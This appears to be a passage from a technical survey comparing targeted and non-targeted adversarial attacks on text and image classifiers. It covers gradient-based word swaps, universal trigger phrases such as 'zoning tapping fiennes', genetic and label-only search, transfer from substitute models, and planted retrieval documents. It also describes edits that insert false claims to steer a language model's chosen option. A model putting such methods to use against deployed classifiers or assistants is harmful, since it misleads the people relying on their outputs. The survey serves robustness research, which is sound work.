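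On AG's News, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, taking about 20 seconds per text. This attack was non-targeted because its loss measured the correct label's lead over the most likely wrong label. A targeted attacker could instead measure how far the target label trails the most likely other label, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. The penalties did not always preserve meaning. In one example, the attack changed the label that GPT-2, another transformer, gave a story about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union from World to Business, but it also replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" and "European Commission" with "eurozone Union".

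### A targeted attack on 14 classes

In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), Liang, Li and colleagues chose in advance which wrong label each attack should produce. They attacked a character-based network that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as Company, Building and Film, and used the gradient to find influential phrases. For each class, they collected the phrases in the training texts where the gradient was largest. The list for Building began with "historic", "building" and "church". They used the same calculation on the text under attack to find which of its phrases mattered most to the current label.

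Liang and colleagues then wrote the edits by hand. They inserted phrases typical of the target class, and they misspelt or removed phrases that supported the correct class. Adding the word "historic" to an entry about the Ugandan stock exchange changed the output from Company, at 99.7% confidence, to Building, at 88.6%. Misspelling "film" as "flim" changed the output for another entry from Film to Company. They checked that this misspelling followed both gradients, raising the loss on Film and lowering the loss on Company.

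Liang and colleagues reported 26 targeted examples. In half of them, they took a single entry about a means of transport and moved it to each of the other 13 classes in turn. This took an average of 5.7 inserted, changed or removed phrases, ranging from three to nine depending on the target. In the other half, they took one entry from each of the remaining classes and moved each to a single target, which took only 2.5 phrases on average. They don't explain how they picked those targets, so they may have picked easy ones. They also give no success rate for a larger set of texts, and each example took about 15 minutes to make.

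Twenty-three students classified the altered texts about as accurately as the originals (94.8% and 94.2%), so the topic was still clear. But some edits added false statements. To get an entry about a light aircraft classified as Film, Liang and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the aircraft had appeared in an American romantic film. A strict requirement to preserve meaning would rule out this edit.

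### Trigger phrases

Wallace and colleagues looked for a single phrase that pushes any input towards a chosen label. They call such a phrase a universal adversarial trigger. The attacker needs the parameters to find the trigger, but can then add it to new texts without any access to the model.

The attacker starts by putting a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. They compute the loss on the target label for each text, average the gradients at each word of the trigger, and use the swap formula to find replacements that should lower the average loss. They then test the best candidates on the batch, keep the most effective one, and move on to the next word.

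For an LSTM that classified film reviews, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this phrase to positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

The results on SNLI are more useful here because SNLI has three labels, entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral, while the film reviews had only two. Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of two models to find single words to add to the start of the second sentence. The table shows the effect on one of those models.

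| Correct label | Target | Added word | Predicted as the target before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Contradiction | nobody | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| Entailment | Neutral | championship | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | nobody | 8.6% | 91.5% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | impress | 10.1% | 36.0% |

No trigger worked well when the target was entailment, although the attacker had the same access as before. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this because its words can't match every first sentence. The high success rates for other targets may also be overstated, because putting "nobody" in front of a sentence may change its meaning, so a reader might sometimes agree with the new label.

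Triggers can also select an answer from a much larger set. Wallace and colleagues attacked a model that answers questions by copying words from a paragraph. To make it answer "new york" to every "where" question, they placed "new york" in front of the paragraph and used the gradient to choose the words around it. The model gave exactly this answer to 46.7% of the questions, compared with 16.9% when they added "new york" alone. When they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" in the finished trigger, the success rate was 49.2%. An attacker with a finished trigger can therefore sometimes change the target without computing another gradient.

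Phrases like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) both look for triggers that read more naturally. The experiments in the 2026 paper cover only sentiment analysis.

### Later uses of the swap estimate

The targeted results above are now mainly of historical interest, since Liang et al. and Wallace et al. attacked small networks that predate today's language models. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* describes a more recent targeted attack on classifiers. It targets the group of labels farthest in meaning from the original text and ranks words by how much they can raise that group's probability.

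The swap estimate is still used, often for other purposes. *CamoDocs* (2026) applies it to documents that an attacker plants in sources from which a language model retrieves information. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to alter a model's output so that another model trained to copy that output learns less. Some attacks that make language models produce a chosen output also use variants of the estimate.

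### Where the estimate fails

The formula is least reliable when the two embeddings are far apart, because the slope of the loss changes between them. Suppose that in the "vote" example the true change in the loss is the estimate plus the square of the distance between the two words' embeddings. For "contest", the true change is then −0.25 instead of −0.78, so the replacement still lowers the loss. The word "orchard", with the embedding (2.2, 0.5), has the lowest estimate of all, −2.0, but its true change is +2.0. An attacker relying on the estimates would choose "orchard" first and make Sports much less likely.

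*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how often such mistakes occur in an attack on a retriever, a system that finds relevant passages for a query. It compared the gradient's estimated ranking of swaps with the true ranking. The gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. Attackers therefore usually use the gradient to make a shortlist, then test the shortlisted swaps with forward passes. Su and colleagues tested 150 candidates at each step. Wallace and colleagues tested 20 for each word of a trigger in film reviews, and found that testing several candidates instead of one greatly improved the results.

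Other methods try to make the estimate more accurate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for words and word fragments that language models handle badly, considers only replacements close to the current one. This makes the estimate more reliable but rules out distant words that might have a larger effect. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) replaces each word in turn with a neutral mask and measures the gradient there. This takes a separate calculation for each word, so a 20-word text needs 20 instead of one.

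The effect of one swap also depends on the others. Two words may each lower the loss on Sports by 0.5 but together lower it by only 0.6, because their effects overlap. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore computed a new gradient after every edit when they attacked a trained model. To produce many examples quickly for training, they chose all the edits from a single gradient, which ignores these interactions.

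Even with a new gradient at each step, the search can get stuck on a text that no single swap improves. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) met this problem in *ADAPT* when they searched for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. Searches that began with different texts often ended with very different losses. To address this, they keep several groups of texts and alternate at random between swaps suggested by the gradient and swaps drawn from the words the model predicts.

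A model's owner can also make its gradients misleading, which slowed but did not stop the HotFlip attack in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020). HotFlip could change the output of a normal sentiment classifier with one swap in 31.7% of cases. Against a version with manipulated gradients, it usually wasted its first swap on the first word of the text, and it needed two swaps in a similar share of cases.

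A gradient can't help if the rules allow no suitable edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to swap whole words in film reviews. They required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and left very common words such as "the" unchanged. Although they had all the parameters, one or two swaps changed the model's classification of only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

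### Whether a targeted attack needs the gradient

Access to model parameters lets an attacker use the gradient to find a successful edit while trying far fewer texts. It doesn't make more edits discoverable in principle. An edit budget allows only a finite number of changed texts, so an attacker who can query the model could try them all. This would find every successful edit, including those that the gradient ranks too low to be tested.

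Liang and colleagues found that they could do without the gradient. They covered one word at a time with spaces and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. About 80% of the influential phrases they found for each class were the same as with the gradient, and the search took 107 hours instead of 116. They still needed the training texts and the model's confidence scores, and they didn't compare success rates on a large set of texts.

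Word statistics were also enough to find some of the triggers. Wallace and colleagues took words that occur unusually often in SNLI's contradiction examples and added them to entailment examples. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced accuracy on those examples to below 4%. But the same approach worked poorly for making a model give a chosen answer to a question. The best of 20 phrases built from word statistics produced "new york" for 19.9% of "where" questions, compared with 46.7% using the gradient.

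The gradient saves the most work when the attacker may use any word, as in a trigger phrase, and much less when only a few near-synonyms would preserve the meaning. SemAttack's full set of substitutes averaged about 12 per word, which leaves about 240 single swaps in a 20-word text, compared with 600,000 when any word is allowed. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities could test all 240 with queries.

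## Targeted attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can't compute a gradient can still send edited texts to the model and keep the edits that help. The number of queries this takes depends mainly on whether the model returns probabilities or only a label.

### Following the target's probability

Suppose the attacker wants the model to label the election story Sports, and the model initially gives that label a probability of 3%. A score-based attacker tries an edit, reads the new probability of Sports, and keeps the edit if the probability has risen. Five kept edits might raise it to 6%, 12%, 22%, 37% and finally 52%. The output stays World until the fifth edit, but the rising probability shows the attacker that the earlier edits are helping.

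The targeted version of BU-SPOF follows the target's probability in this way. Testing an edit costs one query for either goal.

### The genetic algorithm

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma et al., 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps many edited versions of a text and combines the best ones. To make an edit, a procedure called Perturb picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions. It finds up to eight close synonyms in the attacker's own table of word embeddings and uses a language model to select the four that best fit the sentence. It then queries the target model with each one and chooses the synonym that gives the target label the highest probability.

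The full attack goes through these steps:

1. Perturb makes 60 edited copies of the original text, which form the first population.
2. The attacker reads the probability of the target label for each copy. This is the copy's fitness.
3. If the model gives the fittest copy the target label, the attack stops and returns that copy.
4. Otherwise, the fittest copy passes unchanged into the next population. To fill each of the other 59 places, the attacker draws two parents at random, with chances proportional to their fitness, and takes each word of the new text from one parent or the other with equal probability. This is crossover.
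5. Perturb changes one more word in each new text, which is the mutation step, and the attacker returns to step 2.

Suppose a population has three texts, and the model assigns them Sports probabilities of 6%, 3% and 1%. The attacker picks parents in proportion to these probabilities, so the texts are chosen 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If one parent has "vote" changed to "contest" and the other has "defeated" changed to "beat", a quarter of their children inherit both changes. Crossover can therefore combine useful edits that the search found separately.

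The attack fails if it doesn't reach the target within 20 generations or if it changes too many words. Alzantot and colleagues give running times but no query counts. With their settings, the attack would need up to 240 queries per generation, or about 4,800 for a full run, if the attacker reuses the probabilities already obtained in the Perturb step.

Both of their experiments used targeted attacks, but only one had more than two classes. On IMDB film reviews, the attack had to make the model classify positive reviews as negative and vice versa. With only two classes, this is the same as causing any error. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying Perturb repeatedly to a single copy of each review, without a population, succeeded on only 52%.

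The other experiment used SNLI, whose labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. The attack had to change entailment to contradiction or contradiction to entailment, so an output of neutral did not count. It could edit only the second sentence of each pair and change at most a quarter of its words. These sentences averaged nine words, so the limit was usually two words. The attack succeeded on 70% of 500 examples. In one successful attack, replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" changed the output from entailment, with 86% confidence, to contradiction, with 43% confidence.

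Alzantot and colleagues carried out a targeted attack on a text classifier without using its parameters, and Belinkov and Glass don't name it among their exceptions. Its success rate is close to the 72.6% that SemAttack achieved on SNLI with full access to the model, although SemAttack was tested on a stronger model under different rules. Alzantot and colleagues did not run a non-targeted version, so their results don't show how much harder the target made the attack.

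Later researchers often used the algorithm for non-targeted attacks. *TextAttack* (2020), which presents the software library, lists a ready-made version with the same population of 60 and limit of 20 generations, but any misclassification counts as success. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, correctly describe the original as a black-box targeted attack. They object that it chooses words at random, so it may use queries on words irrelevant to the target label. Their own attack, tested on IMDB and AG's News, is non-targeted.

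### Searching with labels alone

In the election example, a hard-label attacker sees the label World after each of the first four edits and Sports after the fifth. The first four edits appear to do nothing, although each one brought the text closer to the target. The attacker can't tell a helpful edit from a harmful one until the target label appears.

Guessing takes longer when only one wrong label will do. Suppose that a model has ten classes, that a random edit changes the label 1% of the time, and that the changed labels land evenly on the nine wrong classes. The expected number of independent attempts is one divided by the chance of success, so causing any error takes 1/0.01 = 100 queries on average. A chosen class comes up in one-ninth of the label changes, or once in 900 edits, so it takes 900 queries on average. The difference matters most when the query budget is small:

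| Query budget | Chance of causing any error | Chance of reaching the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 11% |
| 500 | 99% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 89% |

In practice, label changes are spread unevenly across the wrong classes, because a text is closer to some classes than to others and some models' errors tend towards one class. If five of the nine wrong classes receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 4% and 2% of the label changes and the other four receive 1% each, reaching the most common class takes 167 queries on average and reaching each of the rarest takes 10,000. The average over all nine targets is about 5,500 queries.

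Under these assumptions, an attacker with a randomly drawn target needs at least 900 queries on average. Uneven shares always raise this average, because they add more queries for rare classes than they save on common ones.

An attacker who can read the model's scores can tell in advance which targets are easier to reach, while a hard-label attacker has to find out by trial and error. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a score-based attack on image classifiers, ranks targets by difficulty using the model's ranking of the labels. For a photograph of a person and a horse, the easiest pair of wrong labels to target was "boat" and "car", and the hardest was "dining table" and "aeroplane".

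### Starting from a text with the wrong label

Hard-label attacks reduce guesswork by working back toward the original text. They first find any text, however clumsy, that the model gives the target label. They then make it more like the original, keeping only changes that preserve that label. Each query is useful because it shows whether to keep a change. The attacker can measure similarity to the original without querying the model.

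In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) say they were the first to explore attacks on text models where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Their attack replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words. It then restores original words one at a time, starting with those that most improve similarity to the original text, and stops when a restoration would bring back the correct label. Finally, a genetic algorithm looks for better synonyms for the words that are still changed. It scores candidates by their similarity to the original text because the attacker can't see the model's probabilities.

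The table shows how much the attack improved its texts against BERT. The similarity score compares the embeddings of whole texts and equals 1 for identical texts.

| Dataset | Words changed, at the start and at the end | Similarity, at the start and at the end |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 20.1% and 3.1% | 0.60 and 0.89 |
| Yelp | 24.3% and 6.7% | 0.57 and 0.80 |
| SNLI | 34.6% and 16.7% | 0.22 and 0.45 |

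*HQA-Attack* (2024) starts by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms, then puts original words back.

The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues accepts any wrong label. In one example from a question-answering site with ten topics, it replaced "computer" with "machinery" in a question about antivirus software, and the label changed from Technology to Music. An attacker who wanted Sports would have had to keep trying random synonyms, and might have reached the 30% limit before getting that label.

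The usual solution for images is to start from a real example of the target class. A text attacker can do the same by taking a football report and confirming with one query that the model labels it Sports. This avoids the 900 queries but makes the original meaning much harder to recover.

Suppose the election story and the football report each have 20 words and share none. An attack that starts with synonyms changes six words of the election story, then restores four, leaving two synonyms and nearly the same meaning. An attack that starts with the football report would have to replace all 20 words to recover the election story. If it can replace only 16 before the label changes back to World, four words from the football report remain, perhaps with "striker" where the original had "minister", and the text no longer tells the same story.

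The attacker can replace "striker" with a synonym of "minister" only if the model still outputs Sports, so the football words that the attack depends on tend to remain. This is less of a problem with images, because they share a grid of pixels and the attacker can blend any two of them in any proportion. But two texts may differ in length and grammar, and a half-and-half mixture of their words is usually nonsense.

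A non-targeted test by Maheshwary and colleagues supports the idea that starting further from the original text gives a worse result. When they started the attack with random words from the vocabulary instead of synonyms, the final similarity on Yelp fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and the share of changed words rose from 6.7% to 15.3%, even after attempts to repair the text.

### Label-only targeted attacks on images

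Most published hard-label attacks on text classifiers accept any wrong label, so attacks on image classifiers provide better evidence of how much harder a targeted attack is. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image of the target class, creates variations of it, and uses each one to suggest a direction in which to change the image under attack. It tests each direction with one query. Once it finds a direction that reaches the target class, it uses its remaining queries to make the change smaller.

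Using an image of the target class to suggest a direction mattered more when there were more classes. A direction suggested by an image of some other class reached a randomly chosen target 21% of the time with ten classes, 3.6% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. A direction suggested by an image of the target class reached it 39%, 12% and 10% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues tested both goals on three datasets:

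| Dataset | Classes | Targeted success, 1,000 queries | Targeted success, 5,000 queries | Non-targeted success, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 31.3% | 81.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.3% | 30.4% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 24.6% | 40.2% | 93.9% |

The comparison favours the targeted attack, which could change each pixel three times as much on the two CIFAR datasets and nearly seven times as much on ImageNet. This probably explains its higher success rate on CIFAR-10. It still did much worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so forcing a chosen label is clearly harder there than causing any error. Starting from 30 images of the target class instead of one raised its success rate on ImageNet from 40.2% to 77.4%. Text attackers could also collect many starting texts, but they would still have to restore the original text's meaning.

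### Recent attacks on text

Many recent attacks try to save queries, but few are targeted. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, study how a score-based attacker should decide which word to replace. The common greedy method removes each word in turn and records how far the correct label's probability falls, which takes one query per word before the first replacement. Their method that uses the fewest queries usually removes whole sentences first, then searches for important words within the sentence that matters most.

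Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the greedy method averaged 425 queries on IMDB and succeeded on 99% of reviews. Searching by sentence averaged 362 queries and succeeded on 98%, and both methods kept a similarity of 0.91. On Yelp, searching by sentence took 319 queries, with 97% success and a similarity of 0.87. Against Llama 3, a large language model, searching by sentence took more queries on IMDB than the greedy method, 454 compared with 430.

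These averages include only successful attacks, and every attack aimed only to cause an error, whatever the wrong label. IMDB and this version of Yelp have only two classes, so the results can't be used to judge attacks that choose among several wrong labels. Belde and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on AG's News, where they could have chosen a target label, but they again aimed for any error.

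The same is true of recent hard-label attacks. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) run three existing attacks in sequence under a shared query budget, because different attacks succeed on different texts. They choose the order using their own model and a collection of film reviews, then reuse that order elsewhere. They report better results than the individual attacks on datasets with up to ten classes, but they count any wrong label as a success. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* gives its attacker only labels and 50 example texts. When it attacks language models used as classifiers, it counts any change of label as a success.

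*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tests targeted attacks on Laya, an open model that reads a text with a list of named options and picks one. The 566 test items each have three, five or twelve options. Khan and P wrote 34 edits in advance, most of which add text that names the attacker's option, such as a sentence claiming that a senior reviewer has already confirmed it. The table shows how often at least one edit made Laya choose the attacker's option, counting only items that Laya originally got right.

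| Edits tried per item | Released model | Model trained on other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 26.2% |
| 34 | 93.9% | 57.9% |

The attacker needs only the label to see whether an edit has worked, so hiding the probabilities would not change these results. Repeated attempts help less than the 900-query calculation would suggest, because the attempts are not independent, and on some items most of the edits fail. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five edits with a 39.6% success rate each would work on 92% of items instead of 76.1%.

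These high success rates depend on loose rules about what an edit may change. The original text usually stays intact, but the added sentence makes a false claim that a reader could easily notice. Some of the 34 edits also change the list of options or their descriptions, which an attacker who controls only the text could not do. Laya receives the names of its options as input, so an attacker can write the target option's name into the text. An edit that contained a command but named no option reached the target on only 5% of items. Language models generated the test items and their correct labels, so success rates on real messages could differ.

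### Whether hidden scores or query limits would stop these attacks

A service could block the genetic algorithm and BU-SPOF by returning only labels, but this is a weak defence against non-targeted attacks. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 99.0% of AG's News texts against a word-based network, while PWWS, which uses scores, succeeded on 43.3%. Against BERT on SNLI, the label-only attack succeeded on 94.8% of texts, compared with 78.9% for another score-based attack. Its search can run for 100 generations of 30 texts, so it may have used many more queries than the score-based attacks.

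Some of these successes also changed the correct answer. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence stated that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away. The attack changed "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence, and the output became neutral. That is arguably the correct label for the new pair, since the first sentence doesn't mention skating. In a human check, 92% of the altered SNLI examples kept their original label.

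Hiding scores should hinder a targeted attacker more than a non-targeted one. Suppose a service returns only its top label and that label's probability. If the top label is World, a non-targeted attacker can still see its probability fall from 55% to 48%. But an attacker who wants the output to be Sports can't tell whether the lost seven points went to Sports or Business, and can't track the probability of Sports until it becomes the top label.

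Query limits also hinder targeted attacks more than non-targeted ones. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so a limit of 100 queries per text would stop the greedy method before it had ranked them all. In the ten-class example, the same limit would leave a non-targeted attacker with a 63% chance of success, but a targeted attacker with only 11%. The limit would have to be far lower to stop the attack on Laya, because that attack reached the chosen option on 76% of items with five attempts.

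An attacker can also avoid the query limit by searching on a substitute model. *Q-FAKER* (2025) sends no queries to the real model during the search, then tests a single text on it once. It counts any wrong label as a success.

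## Why targeted attacks carry over poorly from a substitute model

An attacker without a model's parameters can still use gradients by attacking a substitute that does the same task and sending the resulting example to the real model. This succeeds only if the example also works on the real model.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes two ways to build a substitute. The attacker can train one on their own data, but whether the examples transfer then depends partly on luck. If the attacker can query the real model, they can instead train the substitute to copy its outputs. Researchers have copied commercial translators and malware detectors this way.

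*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) counts a non-targeted transfer when the example changes the output of both models, even if they give different wrong labels. For a targeted transfer, both models must give the same wrong label. Suppose an attacker edits the election story until the substitute gives Sports a probability of 0.60. The real model might give the same text 0.40 for Business, 0.35 for World, 0.15 for Sports and 0.10 for Sci/Tech. Its top label is then Business, so the edit transfers as a non-targeted attack but not as a targeted attack aimed at Sports.

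### The experiment on five image classifiers

The best-known evidence comes from work on images. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe their paper, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, as the first study of whether an attacker's chosen label carries over to another model. Papernot and colleagues had already used substitute models to attack services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, but with small datasets.

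Liu and colleagues used five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were ResNets with different numbers of layers, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the correct one, such as "hamster" for a picture of broccoli. They then attacked one network and tested the altered images on the other four. In a second experiment, they attacked four networks together and tested the images on the fifth.

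In the table, the figures for one substitute are averages over the four other networks that could play that role.

| Network under attack | Non-targeted, one substitute | Targeted, one substitute | Non-targeted, four substitutes | Targeted, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 74% | 2.5% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 78% | 1.5% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 1.5% | 98% | 46% |
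| VGG-16 | 80% | 1.3% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 89% | 1.0% | 95% | 11% |

With one substitute, both attacks succeeded against that substitute on all 100 images and changed the images by about the same amount. The gap between roughly 80% and 1.6% therefore comes from transfer, not from difficulty reaching the target on the substitute. When Liu and colleagues increased the average change by about a third, the target still transferred on no more than 5% of images for any pair of networks. With the original amount of change, the target was among the second network's five most likely labels on at most 11% of images.

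The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites another large study in which targeted examples also did not transfer between architectures.

### Attacking several models at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool one more. Their ensemble attack gives each substitute a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimises this loss:

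loss = −log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_k p_k)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first substitute gives the target label, and so on. Liu and colleagues gave all four substitutes equal weight.

The attack raised the average targeted success rate on the fifth network from 1.6% to 32%. It also changed the images more than before, but the test with larger changes and a single substitute rules that out as the main cause. The rates were highest for the ResNets, perhaps because two of their four substitutes were also ResNets. GoogLeNet, which had no similar network among its substitutes, was the hardest to push towards a chosen label, even though it was the easiest to fool with a single substitute.

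The loss can be low even if one substitute doesn't give the target label. For example, if three substitutes give that label a probability of 0.97 and a fourth gives it 0.05, the average is 0.74 and the loss is only 0.30. In the experiment, each substitute gave the target label to between 63% and 99% of the images.

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels irrelevant to the correct one, but only 2% received labels close to the target. With an ensemble, these figures rose to 76% and 18%. They judged closeness by eye because the service used different labels. For one image with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, the service returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

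### Whether decision boundaries explain the gap

Liu and colleagues attribute the results to the boundaries between classes. They mapped the labels that five networks gave to images on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish in the space of possible images. One axis followed VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction. The region with the correct label had nearly the same border in all five networks, so a change that crosses it in one network usually crosses it in the others, which is enough for a non-targeted attack. Farther from the photograph, the networks gave different labels to the same image, so an image that the substitute gives the target label can get some other wrong label from the real model.

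The slice contained between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network. This helps explain why a faster method, which moves the image along a single gradient direction, seldom reached the target even on the substitute. The gradients of different networks were also nearly perpendicular, so a shared gradient direction doesn't explain why the non-targeted attacks transferred.

One photograph and one slice are limited evidence. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between the boundaries of different models and found them close in arbitrary directions, not just in the direction of an attack. They also found that two models share a significant fraction of the space of adversarial examples. These findings support the explanation of non-targeted transfer, but close boundaries around the correct label don't determine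 which wrong label lies beyond them.

Another result suggests that the models partly agree on wrong labels too. When Liu and colleagues made non-targeted images for VGG-16, each of the other networks gave the same wrong label as VGG-16 on 15 to 19 of the 100 images. When they chose the target label, each of the other networks gave it on only one or two images, about a tenth as often.

A likely reason is that a non-targeted search stops in a neighbouring class, and models agree more about neighbouring classes than distant ones. For example, when the image of the anemone fish was moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as an orange. Liu and colleagues chose targets far from the correct label, so closer targets might transfer more often than their 1.6%. The definition in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* would count the 15 to 19 shared errors as targeted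 transfers even though the attacker had no target, so a rate based on it can make targeted transfer look easier than it is.

The ensemble results fit the explanation based on decision boundaries. One adversarial image was made using four substitute networks, with ResNet-101 left out. On a slice of the input space towards that image, the regions that the four substitutes classified as the target almost coincided. ResNet-101's target region was smaller but had nearly the same centre. An ensemble attack searches for images that several models classify as the target, and these are more likely to lie in another model's target region.

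### How tokenisation and training data affect transfer

Two image classifiers can take the same grid of pixels as input, but text models first split their input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or characters depending on the model. Suppose an attacker changes "election" to "electoin" to raise the substitute's probability of Sports. A word-based classifier may treat the misspelling as an unknown word, BERT may split it into several fragments, and a character-based network receives two letters in the wrong order. There is little reason to expect the change to raise the probability of Sports in all three. But all three may fail to recognise "election", which would lower the probability of the correct class, World, and help a non-targeted attacker.

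*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) measured how tokenisation affects transfer by changing one property of a classifier at a time. The baseline was the transfer rate between two classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. In one comparison, using a different tokenisation changed this rate by 0.286, a different architecture by 0.197, and different word embeddings by 0.085. Tokenisation had the largest effect for every attack and dataset tested.

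The same edit can also push a text towards different labels when the models have different training data. If the substitute's training stories mention Jordan mostly as a basketball player, adding the name might push a text towards Sports, while the same edit would move it towards World in a real model trained on stories about the country. Both models probably learned that "election" supports World, so removing that word is more likely to transfer than adding one that supports a particular wrong class.

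Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that text attacks were much less successful when moved to another model or dataset. Some successful transfers may also be illegitimate, because an edit that changes the correct answer tends to change the output of every competent model.

*DecisionRobust* (2026) measured this effect by testing edits made for a decision model called Jev on five other models, without adapting them. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, at least one edit succeeded for 94% of the sentences on Jev and for 65% to 78% on the other models. When edits that changed a sentence's correct label were excluded, the rate fell to 74% on Jev and to 17% to 39% on the others. These percentages are rough because the pool had only 50 sentences.

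### Recent transfer attacks on text classifiers

Three recent attacks use substitutes in different ways, but all of them count any wrong label as a success.

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of four classifiers to attack a fifth. It replaces words with synonyms, which avoids some of the problems with tokenisation, and chooses the synonym that most reduces the correct label's lead over the most likely wrong one. It first makes more replacements than the edit budget allows, then undoes the least useful ones until the text is within budget. It repeats this search ten times for each of four sets of ensemble weights, ranks the resulting texts by how well they fool the ensemble after further small changes, and tries the best ten on the fifth classifier.

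The weights and the ranking add little to the success rate. Against BERT on AG's News, the rate fell from 58.8% to 57.3% with random weights and to 58.4% without the ranking. An earlier ensemble attack based on TextFooler reached 12.7%, so most of the improvement probably comes from the search for replacement words.

*Q-FAKER* gives the attacker less information. Its substitute is GPT-2 with one added layer of about 1,000 trainable parameters, trained on a different dataset from the real model's. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on one collection of emails, the attacker trains the substitute on another. The attack keeps the first half of the text and uses the substitute's gradient to steer GPT-2 as it writes a new second half. Human raters gave the new texts about 3.8 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, which is a looser standard than replacing a few words with synonyms.

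The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* builds its substitute from the real model's answers to 50 example texts. It sorts these texts and their labels into three groups by meaning and trains the substitute to predict the group. It then replaces words in each new text with synonyms to move the text towards the most distant group, called the "farthest label".

Despite its name, this "farthest-label targeted attack" has a non-targeted goal. The search stops when the substitute predicts any different group, or when the text has changed too much, so the farthest label only guides the search. This guidance is still useful because a text that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary may not cross the real model's. Steering towards the farthest label raised the average success rate from 37.1% to 45.5% and slightly reduced similarity to the original text.

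The table shows selected results for the three attacks. The number of tries excludes the last attack's 50 initial queries.

| Attack | Real model | Dataset and number of classes | Tries per text | Success with any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | BERT | AG's News, 4 | 10 | 58.8% |
| SEP-Attack | GPT-3.5 | AG's News, 4 | 10 | 32.3% |
| SEP-Attack | BERT | IMDB, 2 | 10 | 99.1% |
| Q-FAKER | BERT | EDENCE (sensitive information), 2 | 1 | 54.6% |
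| Q-FAKER | BERT | Enron (spam), 2 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Dynamic outputs | GPT-4.1 | Emotion, 6 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Dynamic outputs | GPT-4.1 | Emotion, 6 | 5 | 75.2% |
| Dynamic outputs | GPT-4o | SST5 (film reviews), 5 | 1 | 32.0% |

The results on IMDB, EDENCE and Enron apply to both targeted and non-targeted attacks because each dataset has only two classes. Some successes on SST5 are very easy, since a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success.

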